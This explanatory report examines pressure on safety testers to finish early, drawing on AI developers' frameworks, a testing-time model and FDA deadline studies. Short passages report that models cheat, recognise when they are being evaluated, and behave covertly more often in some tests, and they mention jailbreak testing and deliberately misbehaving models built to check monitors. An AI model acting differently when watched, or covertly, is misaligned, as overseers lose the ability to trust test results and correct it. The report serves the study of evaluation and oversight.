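# Pressure from Political and Executive Overseers to Shorten AI Safety Testing

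## Who decides when safety testing is finished

Before a company launches an airliner, a medical device or an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model, specialists test it for hazards. They could always run another test, so somebody has to decide when they have done enough. Often that person, who may be a minister, a member of the White House staff or a chief executive, is also responsible for the programme's timetable. Such people sometimes press the specialists to finish sooner, and at other times hold back a product that the specialists would have released.

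### The parties

An overseer is a political or executive person or body with authority over a technical team's timetable, budget or decisions. The technical team is the group of specialists, inside a company or a government body, who test a product's safety or review the evidence for it. AI companies also bring in outside testers: non-profit groups, specialist firms, and government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026. The release decision is the decision to launch, approve or certify, whether or not the testers make it.

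OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides these powers unusually explicitly. A panel of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board of directors may reverse that decision. The group cannot stop a launch by withholding its opinion (OpenAI's word is "filibuster"), because leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so the advisers depend for their positions on leadership that may want to overrule them.

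Anthropic, a rival developer, seems to spread the power to decide more widely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's 2026 policy as creating veto points for senior executives, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when capabilities advance sharply, but points out that the company can rewrite the policy at any time.

### What testers do before a release

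Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could help a malicious person do, or could do by itself. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. It looks for abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biological weapons, its testers check whether the model can supply sensitive help at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Because safety training teaches a model to refuse such requests, they use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best software tools available. Most of these tests run automatically, and the results are compared with warning levels the company sets beforehand. If the company's advisory group wants more evidence, experts probe the model by hand or run laboratory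 studies. OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

When a model has a dangerous ability, testers try to defeat the safeguards around it. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and record how much effort each one took. They may also count how many accounts an attacker can open before anyone notices, or measure how long the company takes to fix a known weakness.

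Testers also use staged environments and hostile requests to see whether the model deceives people or takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. They may deliberately train a model to misbehave to see whether the monitoring software catches it. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models cheat more than they used to and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. Good behaviour in tests is therefore becoming weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

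According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra while it ran more evaluations. By 1 September, more than three weeks later, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says more generally that the company has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Under a default like that, unfinished testing leads to more caution, whereas without one, people can easily assume a hazard is absent when nobody has had time to look for it.

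Outside testers repeat or extend some of this work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements, in which outside groups run their own tests, review the company's methods, or supply subject experts who try out the model on realistic tasks. Some receive early versions with fewer safeguards. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. OpenAI offers them payment that doesn't depend on the result. These testers are outside the company's chain of command, but the company controls what they see and when. Chan told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side," and he attributed short testing times and limited access to that dependence.

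Law has begun to reduce this dependence slightly. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must submit a safety report before release that covers any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028, though those audits concern compliance. UK AISI considers the science still too young for outside testers to issue safety certificates.

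### Premature release and needless delay

A release is premature if the product has a serious hazard that more testing would have found. A hazard that no further test would have revealed does not make the release premature. A delay is needless if further testing is worth less than the time it takes. A delay can still be justified when the extra tests find nothing, because the testers could not have known that beforehand.

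People usually blame testers for premature release and overseers for needless delay. The testers sign the safety report, so when the product hurts someone, investigators want to know who missed the hazard. The overseer promised the date, so voters, shareholders and customers complain to the overseer when it slips. That gives testers a reason to ask for another week and overseers a reason to refuse it, even if everyone involved is competent and honest. But an overseer who ignored a written warning will share the blame for the harm, and patients waiting for a drug may well blame the reviewers for the delay.

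Overseers in both companies and government sometimes favor delay. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remained on hold, while it strengthened its safeguards. That November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The Trump administration also asked OpenAI to stagger a release over security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

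### The forms pressure takes

An overseer who wants testing to end sooner has several ways to bring that about:

- A date fixed before testing starts. A minister might promise a launch in a speech before the reviewers have received the file.
- A shorter testing window, which is the time between the testers' first access to a product and the date by which they must report. Some AI testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks.
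- Fewer staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
- A narrower question. A chief executive might ask only whether the new model is more dangerous than the last one, when the testers wanted to know how dangerous it is.
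- An override, which is an overseer's decision to release, or to hold back, against the technical team's recommendation. A chief executive might read a recommendation to wait and launch the next morning.
- Removal of the person who objects. An agency head might transfer a reviewer who refuses to sign.

Overriding testers leaves more evidence than restricting their work. An override produces two contradictory documents, and an investigator can find both. Testers given a short window or a narrow question can truthfully report that they found no hazard, and readers may never learn how little they had time to examine. Access limits have the same effect. Axios found that outside testers often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on its use, so they may complete much less than a full week of testing in a week.

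The length of a safety testing period depends partly on when it starts. annawang (2026) notes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that the period could start with the first saved version of a model, the final one, or any version similar enough to represent what the company deploys. A company that hands over an early version can therefore offer a long testing period but leave testers only a few days with the product that people will use. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups test models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

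### Undue pressure and legitimate direction

Some pressure on testers is legitimate. How much risk a society or a company should accept depends on values and on who bears the consequences, and expertise in testing does not settle that question. An elected or appointed overseer can properly decide it and answer for the decision afterwards. But the overseer's rank has no bearing on what the tests found.

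Undue pressure changes a technical finding, or the time needed to reach it, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. An overseer does not exert undue pressure by spotting a statistical error and getting the finding corrected, or by showing that the remaining tests merely repeat earlier ones. Evidence about the downsides of waiting also counts, since otherwise no overseer could ever properly end testing.

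Deciding how sure testers must be, and which hazards they must rule out, falls between the roles of tester and overseer. An overseer may legitimately set that standard before the results arrive, as a judgment about risk. But an overseer who relaxes it after a bad result, with no new argument, has in effect changed the finding.

During an epidemic, a minister might cut the review of a vaccine from six weeks to three. If the vaccine works, people can get it at once, and it would prevent 100 deaths a day, the cut saves about 2,100 lives. The reviewers can estimate what the last three weeks of checking might reveal, and the minister can weigh that against the deaths. This is legitimate direction because the reason bears directly on what the extra time is worth. It stops being legitimate if the minister tells the reviewers to call a side effect rare before they have had time to count it, or presents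 the short review to the public as a full one. The minister may also have an election in mind. Outsiders cannot know the minister's motives, but they can check whether the minister asked what the cut would leave unexamined and whether the published decision includes the answer. They can also ask whether the minister first tried adding reviewers, which can save time without giving up any evidence.

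The case is harder when a chief executive moves a launch forward after testers ask for two more weeks. Rules like OpenAI's give the chief executive the authority to do this. But when someone accepts a remaining risk, it has normally been estimated, and here the tests behind the estimate are incomplete. Whether the decision amounts to undue pressure depends largely on the reason for it. If the chief executive believes the outstanding tests are redundant, that is a claim about evidence that the testers can answer. If the reason is that a rival plans to launch on Friday, the date has no bearing on what the tests might find, and cutting them short to meet it looks like undue pressure even though the company's rules permit it.

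A chief executive could reply that falling behind also harms safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company does more to move the rest of the industry towards good practice when it leads, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The argument deserves consideration, but someone other than the chief executive should judge it, because the company making it stands to profit and it would support almost any early launch by any company that thinks itself careful.

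If testers ask for two more weeks and the chief executive launches anyway, the record should still include their request, whatever the reason for launching. If the company states plainly which tests are unfinished, the decision is an override, and the board and the public can judge it as one. If the chief executive has the testers trim their plan until it looks complete, that is undue pressure, because it changes their finding. As a compromise, the company can launch on the earlier date with the safeguards the model would need if the unfinished tests had gone badly.

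### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show how often such pressure occurs and what effects it has. Mathematical models show what follows from assumptions about what overseers and testers want, but real people may not fit those assumptions. Statistical studies compare many decisions, such as the approvals a regulator issued just before a deadline and those it issued earlier. These studies can detect an average effect that no single case would reveal, but products approved just before the deadline may differ from the others in ways unrelated to haste.

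Surveys measure how many specialists say they have felt pressure, but the number whose findings changed may be higher or lower. Experiments can isolate a cause, though usually with lower stakes than a real launch.

Official inquiries, such as those into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, can obtain internal documents and testimony and trace one decision closely. But inquiries usually follow disasters, and someone who studies only disasters cannot tell how often the same pressure did no harm. Needless delays rarely lead to inquiries, because the people who would have benefited from an earlier release are hard to identify. Much of the evidence about AI companies comes from press reports and the companies' own policies. The press reports are recent and often rely on unnamed sources with a stake in the dispute. The policies list the rules a company has set for itself, but they don't show whether it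 follows them under pressure.

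## What theory predicts about testing time and overruled experts

To decide when to stop testing, engineers and economists weigh the harm that more testing would prevent against the losses from waiting. A simple model with four numbers shows how far apart an overseer's and a tester's preferred stopping dates can be, even when they agree on every fact.

### A model of testing time

Suppose a product has a serious hazard with probability p. Testing finds the hazard at a rate of λ per week, so the chance of having missed it shrinks by the same proportion every week. After T weeks, the product has an undetected hazard with probability p·exp(−λT). A hazard that reaches the public does harm worth H. Each week of testing costs c, which covers the testers' wages and whatever people lose by not having the product yet. The expected cost of testing for T weeks is then

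pH·exp(−λT) + cT

The first term falls as testing continues and the second rises. The total is lowest at the moment when further testing prevents harm exactly as fast as it adds cost, which is

T* = ln(pHλ/c)/λ

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If p = 0.1, λ = 0.5, H = $1,000 million and c = $5 million, T* is about 4.6 weeks. By then, the chance of an undetected hazard has fallen from 10% to 1%. Another full week of testing would cost $5 million and prevent only about $3.9 million of expected harm.

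Suppose the overseer who sets the date counts only one fifth of the harm, perhaps because most of it would fall on strangers. For this overseer, H is effectively 200, so they stop testing after about 1.4 weeks. A tester who counts all of the harm but only one fifth of the cost of delay would continue for about 7.8 weeks. The table shows the total cost of each choice to everyone, in millions of dollars.

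| Who chooses the length | Weeks | Chance of an undetected hazard | Expected harm | Cost of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who feels every cost | 4.6 | 1% | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Overseer who feels one fifth of the harm | 1.4 | 5% | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Tester who feels one fifth of the cost of delay | 7.8 | 0.2% | 2 | 39 | 41 |

Here the overseer wastes about $24 million by testing too little, and the tester wastes about $8 million by testing too long. With a safer product, the tester wastes more than the overseer. If p is 2% instead of 10%, the best length is 1.4 weeks, at a total cost of about $17 million. The same overseer would skip testing, at a cost of $20 million, while the same tester would insist on 4.6 weeks, at a cost of $25 million. Which of them wastes more also depends on how strong each bias is. With the original numbers, an overseer who felt half the harm would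 waste only about $3 million, less than the tester.

Even the best choice in the table leaves a 1% chance of an undetected hazard, so a single premature release does not prove that anyone decided badly.

Software engineers have used formulas like this for decades. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella credit one of the same form to Okumoto and Goel (1980), whose formula covers many bugs rather than the single hazard in the example above. In *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) point out that a firm can include the cost of late delivery in the weekly cost of testing, and that if this cost is high enough, the best testing time is zero. In the example, the best testing time is zero if a week's delay costs $50 million or more.

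Dalal and Mallows published a more flexible rule in 1988. It lets testers decide as they go whether to stop, by comparing the number of bugs found so far with a threshold that rises over time. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) simulates a case in which fixing bugs after release is fairly cheap. The best time to stop was after 82 days, when testers had found 989 of the 1,250 bugs.

The simple model assumes that λ is constant, so serious findings should become rarer by the same proportion each week. A testing log in which they cluster near the end would refute this. The model also implies that an overseer who bears more of the harm, for instance through legal liability, will test for longer. In the example, raising the overseer's share from one fifth to one half lengthens testing from 1.4 to 3.2 weeks. If real testing windows did not lengthen after such a change, something other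 than this trade-off would have to be determining them.

### Where the model falls short

Nobody knows λ in advance, so testers have to estimate it from what they have found so far, and early estimates can be poor. Nagaraju and Fiondella replayed the records of a software project with 397 known faults, re-estimating the best release date as the data came in. Releasing the first time the formula signaled to stop would have cost about 21% more than releasing on the best date. Waiting for 20 more updates cut the excess to about 5%. They used one dataset and illustrative costs, and assumed that the software had no faults beyond those on record, so the percentages will not carry over to other products. Still, the result gives overseers a reason to be wary of the first encouraging estimate.

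Slower tests justify a longer testing window only up to a point. If λ in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the best length rises from 4.6 to 6.4 weeks, because the testers need more time to find the same things. If λ falls to 0.05, the tests are too weak to justify any delay. A tester who asks for more time because progress is slow and an overseer who calls the remaining tests useless may therefore disagree only about λ.

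The model also assumes that the fifth week of testing looks for the same things as earlier weeks, but late tests often look for different things. If automated tests like OpenAI's filled the first two weeks, the overseer's 1.4-week window would leave out the experts who probe a model by hand, and the harm from the cut would depend on what only they could have found. Later work on software, including *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019), accounts for the size of faults instead of assuming they are all alike.

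With AI models, extra weeks of testing may be worth less because the models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models picked out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell the difference, but they note that models acting on that knowledge could bias results either way. A model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

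The evidence is mixed on whether models act on their awareness of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, in which models behaved covertly more often after researchers suppressed their reasoning about being in a test. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in which adding or removing such reasoning changed their answers little or not at all.

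Suppose half of all serious hazards never show up in tests because the model behaves differently there. The best testing time in the example then falls from 4.6 weeks to 3.2, while the chance of an undetected hazard when testing ends rises from 1% to 6%. More testing time would do little to reduce that 6%. Testers would need tests that the model cannot recognise, or safeguards that work even if the tests missed something.

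### Formal and real authority

The calculations so far assume that the testers work equally hard however the overseer behaves. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give a reason to doubt that. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If a chief executive signs whatever the safety team recommends because nobody else understands the tests, the executive has formal authority and the team has real authority.

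In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth, and they may prefer different ones. The subordinate recommends a project, but a superior who has learned the values picks her own favourite regardless. If she has learned nothing, she accepts the recommendation, because she might otherwise pick a project that would do serious damage.

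If the superior becomes informed with probability E, the subordinate's own discoveries affect the choice only in the remaining 1 − E of cases. The subordinate therefore works up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in, which Aghion and Tirole write as

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

Here e is the subordinate's chance of becoming informed, g′(e) is the cost of raising that chance slightly, and b is what the subordinate gains from the preferred project. As E rises, the left side shrinks and the subordinate makes less effort to become informed.

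In a simple example, the costs are set so that e equals 1 − E. If the superior is informed 20% of the time, the subordinate is informed 80% of the time, and at least one of them knows the answer in 84% of cases. If the superior triples her own chance of knowing to 60%, the subordinate's falls to 40%, and the organisation is less informed overall because at least one of them knows in only 76% of cases.

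In the model, an uninformed superior defers, but in a release decision, an overseer who knows nothing about a test can still order a launch. This weakens the tester's incentive in much the same way, because finding a hazard is less worthwhile if it will not change the launch date. The organisation may lose more than in the model, since the overseer has learned nothing that could replace the work the tester did not do.

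Closer supervision can sometimes increase effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their case with embezzlement and tax evasion, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. By that reasoning, an overseer who checks whether testers ran the tests they promised should get more work from them, while one who replaces their conclusions should get less. Experts might also prepare a finding more carefully if they expect to defend it, and psychologists study this possibility in experiments on accountability.

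Frequent overruling can also make subordinates less open. If a subordinate and a superior want very different things, the subordinate may withhold early information that would help the superior investigate, because an informed superior is more likely to overrule. A tester, for example, might not say which results look weak.

Aghion and Tirole do not conclude that superiors should always delegate the decision. Superiors who delegate lose control, and a tester with the final say might choose 7.8 weeks when 4.6 would be best. They suggest that a superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters, which preserves the subordinates' reason to investigate everything else. This helps safety testers only a little, because a release is usually important.

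In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who is short of time investigates less and accepts more of the subordinate's recommendations, so urgency gives the subordinate more real authority. But the model takes the subordinate's own investigation time as given, and pressure to shorten safety testing reduces that time.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2012) tested the model in a laboratory. Participants worked in pairs, and the one in charge could delegate the decision before both chose how much effort to put into learning about the projects. Behaviour changed in the directions the model predicts, but the loss of effort was larger than predicted. Between 30% and 50% of subordinates chose zero effort, even though a little effort cost almost nothing and would nearly always have been profitable. Those in charge delegated in only about 40% of the cases where doing so would have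 raised their expected earnings, and they were less willing to delegate again after being overruled. Unlike these participants, safety testers have a professional duty to find problems, and conscience or concern for their reputations may keep them working after an override.

The theory would be weakened if overseers began to overrule a technical team more often and the team kept running as many optional tests as before. Counting overrides is a poor way to check this because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, subordinates who expect a refusal stop proposing what they want. A low count may therefore mean that the overseer trusts the testers or that the testers have stopped asking for more time.

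### Regulators who protect a reputation

Many regulators hold formal authority themselves and may have their own reasons to take longer than an overseer would like. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, as guarding its reputation for keeping consumers safe. That reputation wins the agency public support, discretion from politicians and capable staff. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that the most vivid event in building it was FDA officer Frances Kelsey's refusal to allow thalidomide onto the American market. The drug caused irreversible birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

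In Carpenter's model, the agency receives trial results over time. These reflect the drug's true rate of harm plus random variation, so the agency's estimate improves the longer it waits. Because approval is hard to undo, the agency keeps waiting after the benefits seem to outweigh the danger, until they also outweigh the value of what it could still learn. That value shrinks as the evidence builds up.

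*Drug Kingpin*, a critic's review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Carpenter's later book on the FDA, stresses that approving a harmful drug exposes a regulator to attack from the press, patient groups and Congress, while a mistaken delay is much less visible. In the testing model, such a regulator bears most of H but only part of c, which puts it close to the tester who stops at 7.8 weeks.

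But concern for reputation can also speed up a decision. Organised patients, such as people with AIDS, can make delay politically damaging, and in Carpenter's model the agency responds to them. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that under some conditions the FDA will assist drug development and put less emphasis on safety. *Reputation and Power* therefore treats the agency's reputation as both the main source of its power and a limit on that power.

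The model predicts that the first drugs for a disease will get quicker decisions than later ones, even if the later ones are known to be better, because the first approvals satisfy the patients who were pressing for a treatment. It also predicts quicker decisions for companies that submit many products, even when their safety records are below average, because the agency is less uncertain about them. If neither order of entry nor the agency's familiarity with a company affected approval times, the theory would be wrong.

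Earlier studies had found that large and experienced companies got faster approvals. Carpenter shows that an agency favouring no company could produce this pattern, which many scholars had taken as a sign of capture, meaning that the industry had gained control of its regulator. The pattern alone therefore supports neither explanation. A better test would compare companies that are equally familiar to the agency but differ in political influence. If the more influential ones still got faster decisions, capture would be the more likely explanation.

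### Why decisions bunch before a deadline

Politicians who find a regulator too slow often impose a review deadline. In *The Downside of Deadlines*, Carpenter and Grimmer (2009) model the deadline as a bonus that the regulator earns by approving a product on time. The bonus might be money or relief from criticism. Because it makes approval more attractive, the regulator accepts weaker evidence until the deadline passes, then returns to its normal standard.

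A reviewer might usually want to be 95% sure that a drug is safe but settle for 90% to meet a deadline. The reviewer will therefore approve a drug at 92% before the deadline. The day after, every drug still waiting is below 90%, so approvals stop until more evidence brings one to 95%. The incentive to accept weaker evidence is strongest on the last day, because a reviewer with two months left can wait for more data and still collect the bonus for meeting the deadline, while one who waits on the last day loses it.

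In this model a larger bonus shortens reviews and usually increases wrongful approvals, and it never reduces them. In Carpenter and Grimmer's simulations, changing the bonus made almost no difference to errors while the bonus was small, but a large difference over a narrow range. An overseer who applied a little pressure and saw no harm could wrongly conclude that more pressure would be safe too. Review times can also become less predictable, because some products get through before the deadline and the rest wait until well after it. An earlier version, *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2007), adds that regulators can make more errors when part of the evidence consists of rare but stark events, as it often does with serious side effects.

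Moving the deadline back may not help, because if the bonus stays the same, the lower standard applies for longer and more products pass under it. This result assumes that only approval earns the bonus. Many real deadlines require a decision either way, and a reviewer who can meet the date by refusing might instead reject good products.

The theory would be wrong if approvals neither rose before the deadline nor dropped after it. A rise before the deadline would not confirm the theory, because reviewers might work harder as the date approaches without lowering their standards. The theory also predicts that products approved just before the deadline later cause more safety problems than others, which is a stronger test. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) examined this link between deadlines and drug safety at the FDA in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*.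 Approvals may cluster even without a legal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world also surge in December and at the end of each month.

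## What happens when reviewers face a deadline

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees to help the FDA hire reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. Researchers can look up when each drug was approved and whether it later proved dangerous, so the act offers something close to a natural experiment on safety reviewers under time pressure.

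### Fees in exchange for deadlines

The act set deadlines for the FDA to review drugs, counted from the day a company submitted them. The FDA had six months for a priority drug, meaning one that treats an illness with no satisfactory therapy or improves significantly on existing treatments. It had 12 months for a standard drug, reduced to 10 after 1997. The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, and Carpenter and colleagues explain that failure put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. Once reviewers missed a drug's deadline, that drug could no longer count towards the year's target, so they had much less reason to hurry it.

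Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA's drug centre also grew, from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so faster reviews were not necessarily less careful. Comparing drugs from before and after the act therefore mixes the effect of the deadlines with that of extra staff. Comparing approvals made just before a deadline with other approvals under the same act comes closer to isolating the deadline's effect.

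Carpenter and colleagues first estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month, using 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the act, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and nearly 12 times as likely as in its eighth. Before the act, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. For standard drugs, the likelihood of approval peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 when it was 10 months. It is hard to see what else could have moved the peak, although the drop after the 10-month deadline was small enough to be chance.

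Drug approvals bunch before a deadline, much as Carpenter and Grimmer's model predicts. Researchers had to follow the drugs after approval to see whether reviewers had also accepted weaker evidence.

### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008 that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce their numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also pointed out that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline.

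Carpenter then acknowledged mistakes in the data but said the FDA's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. In the corrected figures, which cover 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near their deadlines later had severe safety problems. Fierce Healthcare reports that 5% of the 226 other drugs did. The odds of such problems (the chance that they occur divided by the chance that they do not) were about 3.4 times as high for the drugs approved near their deadlines.

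Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If mistaken dates had put four of the 13 in the wrong group, the gap between the groups would shrink from 10 percentage points to about four. The two sides also seem to have classified drugs differently, since only 28% of the drugs in the corrected data were last-minute approvals, far from a vast majority. With so few bad outcomes, whether the data show any effect could depend on how accurate the records are.

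In a larger analysis, published in the American Journal of Political Science in 2012, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They counted an approval as last-minute if it came in the deadline month or the month before. They adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The table shows the odds of each problem for last-minute approvals relative to other drugs, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

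| Problem after approval | Relative odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal of one form or dose, for any reason | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Last-minute approvals also had about 70% more safety alerts. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate of the deadline's effect on them is very imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from a 50% increase in the odds of withdrawal to a thirtyfold increase.

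Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications at that stage. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers. Drugs approved at the last minute seemed even less likely to go before one, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

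Reviewers' work in those weeks affects more than whether a drug goes on sale. As Cohen and colleagues point out, reviewers also approve particular doses, uses and warnings. A hurried reviewer might correctly approve a useful drug but miss a dangerous interaction with another medicine.

*Time Enough for Safety*, a published comment from the FDA's side by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argued that the new analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed a reply to the 2008 study. After cleaning the data and adding the missing factors, the three found that the link between time pressure and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". This considerably weakens the case against deadlines, but it does not show that they are harmless, since a sample with so few withdrawals could easily miss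 a real effect.

Some of these hazards may have been undetectable during review. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked for early signs of trouble in the information available at approval. Priority drugs, and drugs that already carried a boxed warning, were more likely to have serious problems later. Most other easily quantified facts did not predict these problems, and Schick and colleagues concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid them with the data they currently receive. If so, many of the approvals were not premature. But a reviewer with more time might notice something hard to quantify, such as an odd cluster of symptoms in one trial, or ask the company for more data.

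Another difficulty is that nobody assigned drugs to the last two months at random. Reviewers may approve the simple cases early and leave the difficult ones until the deadline, in which case last-minute approvals would have more problems even if nobody rushed. Reviewers may also let the most worrying drugs run past the deadline, which would make last-minute approvals look safer. Carpenter and colleagues also compared drugs with similar measured characteristics, but they concede that this cannot rule out unmeasured differences.

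None of these studies can measure how many good drugs reviewers rejected to meet a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues left out drugs that never won approval, partly because the FDA does not publish consistent data on them. If deadlines also cause hasty rejections, patients lose treatments and the published statistics do not include those losses.

### Deadlines that no law set

One way around the selection problem is to study dates unrelated to how long a drug has been under review. Cohen and colleagues used the surges in approvals in December and at the end of each month. The FDA made 15% of its approvals in December, compared with the 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In their sample from Europe and Asia, the December share was 21%.

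They know of no country that formally judges its drug regulator on year-end output, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. They suggest that reviewers simply like to finish pending work. Approval patterns before holidays support this explanation. Approvals rose only in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving, and only in the Asian countries in the week before Lunar New Year.

Drugs approved in December later drew about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved that year for the same disease. The estimates were similar for the United States and the European Union, although the American one fell just short of statistical significance. Drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving also drew more reports in the United States but not in the European Union. Drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year were no less safe in either place, as one would expect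 if the cause is the reviewers' own approaching holidays. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug drew about 10% more reports.

Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Regulators might save their hardest cases for December. But the December drugs were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in the part of the body's machinery they act on.
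- Companies might time their riskiest applications so that the decision falls in a busy month. But American drugs whose official deadline fell in December had no more reported problems than others.
- December drugs might simply have more users, and therefore more reports. But the American result held after adjustments for the size of each drug's market.

These checks make the study harder to dismiss than the work on legal deadlines. Reports of adverse effects are also far more common than withdrawals, so the result does not depend on just a dozen drugs. However, the reports are a cruder measure, because doctors and patients fail to report many side effects and a report does not prove that the drug caused the effect.

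A reviewer could meet a deadline by either refusing or approving a drug. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers lean towards approval because agencies publicise how many drugs they approve, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. A refusal also brings immediate protests from the company and perhaps from patients. Carpenter, by contrast, describes an agency that delays because it fears blame for harm. Both accounts can be true of the same agency if fear of blame sets its usual standard and a deadline briefly lowers it.

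Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year. American and European regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved in other months average about 1,200 adverse reports each. If the December drugs draw 20% more, that adds about 18,500 reports, of which roughly 7.6% involve a death. Other assumptions give totals of up to 9,000 deaths a year. The calculation assumes that all these drugs would have won approval eventually, with better instructions on dose and use. It also leaves out the patients whom earlier approval helped. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a laxer December might do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious. But the remedy for excessive caution would be to lower the standard all year, rather than only before the holidays.

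### Patent examiners with less time

Patent offices offer evidence from outside medicine. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, mainly by searching for earlier inventions like it. Frakes and Wasserman put the average time for an application at 19 hours. Examiners get fewer hours per application with each promotion, and those at the highest grade get about half as many as those at the lowest.

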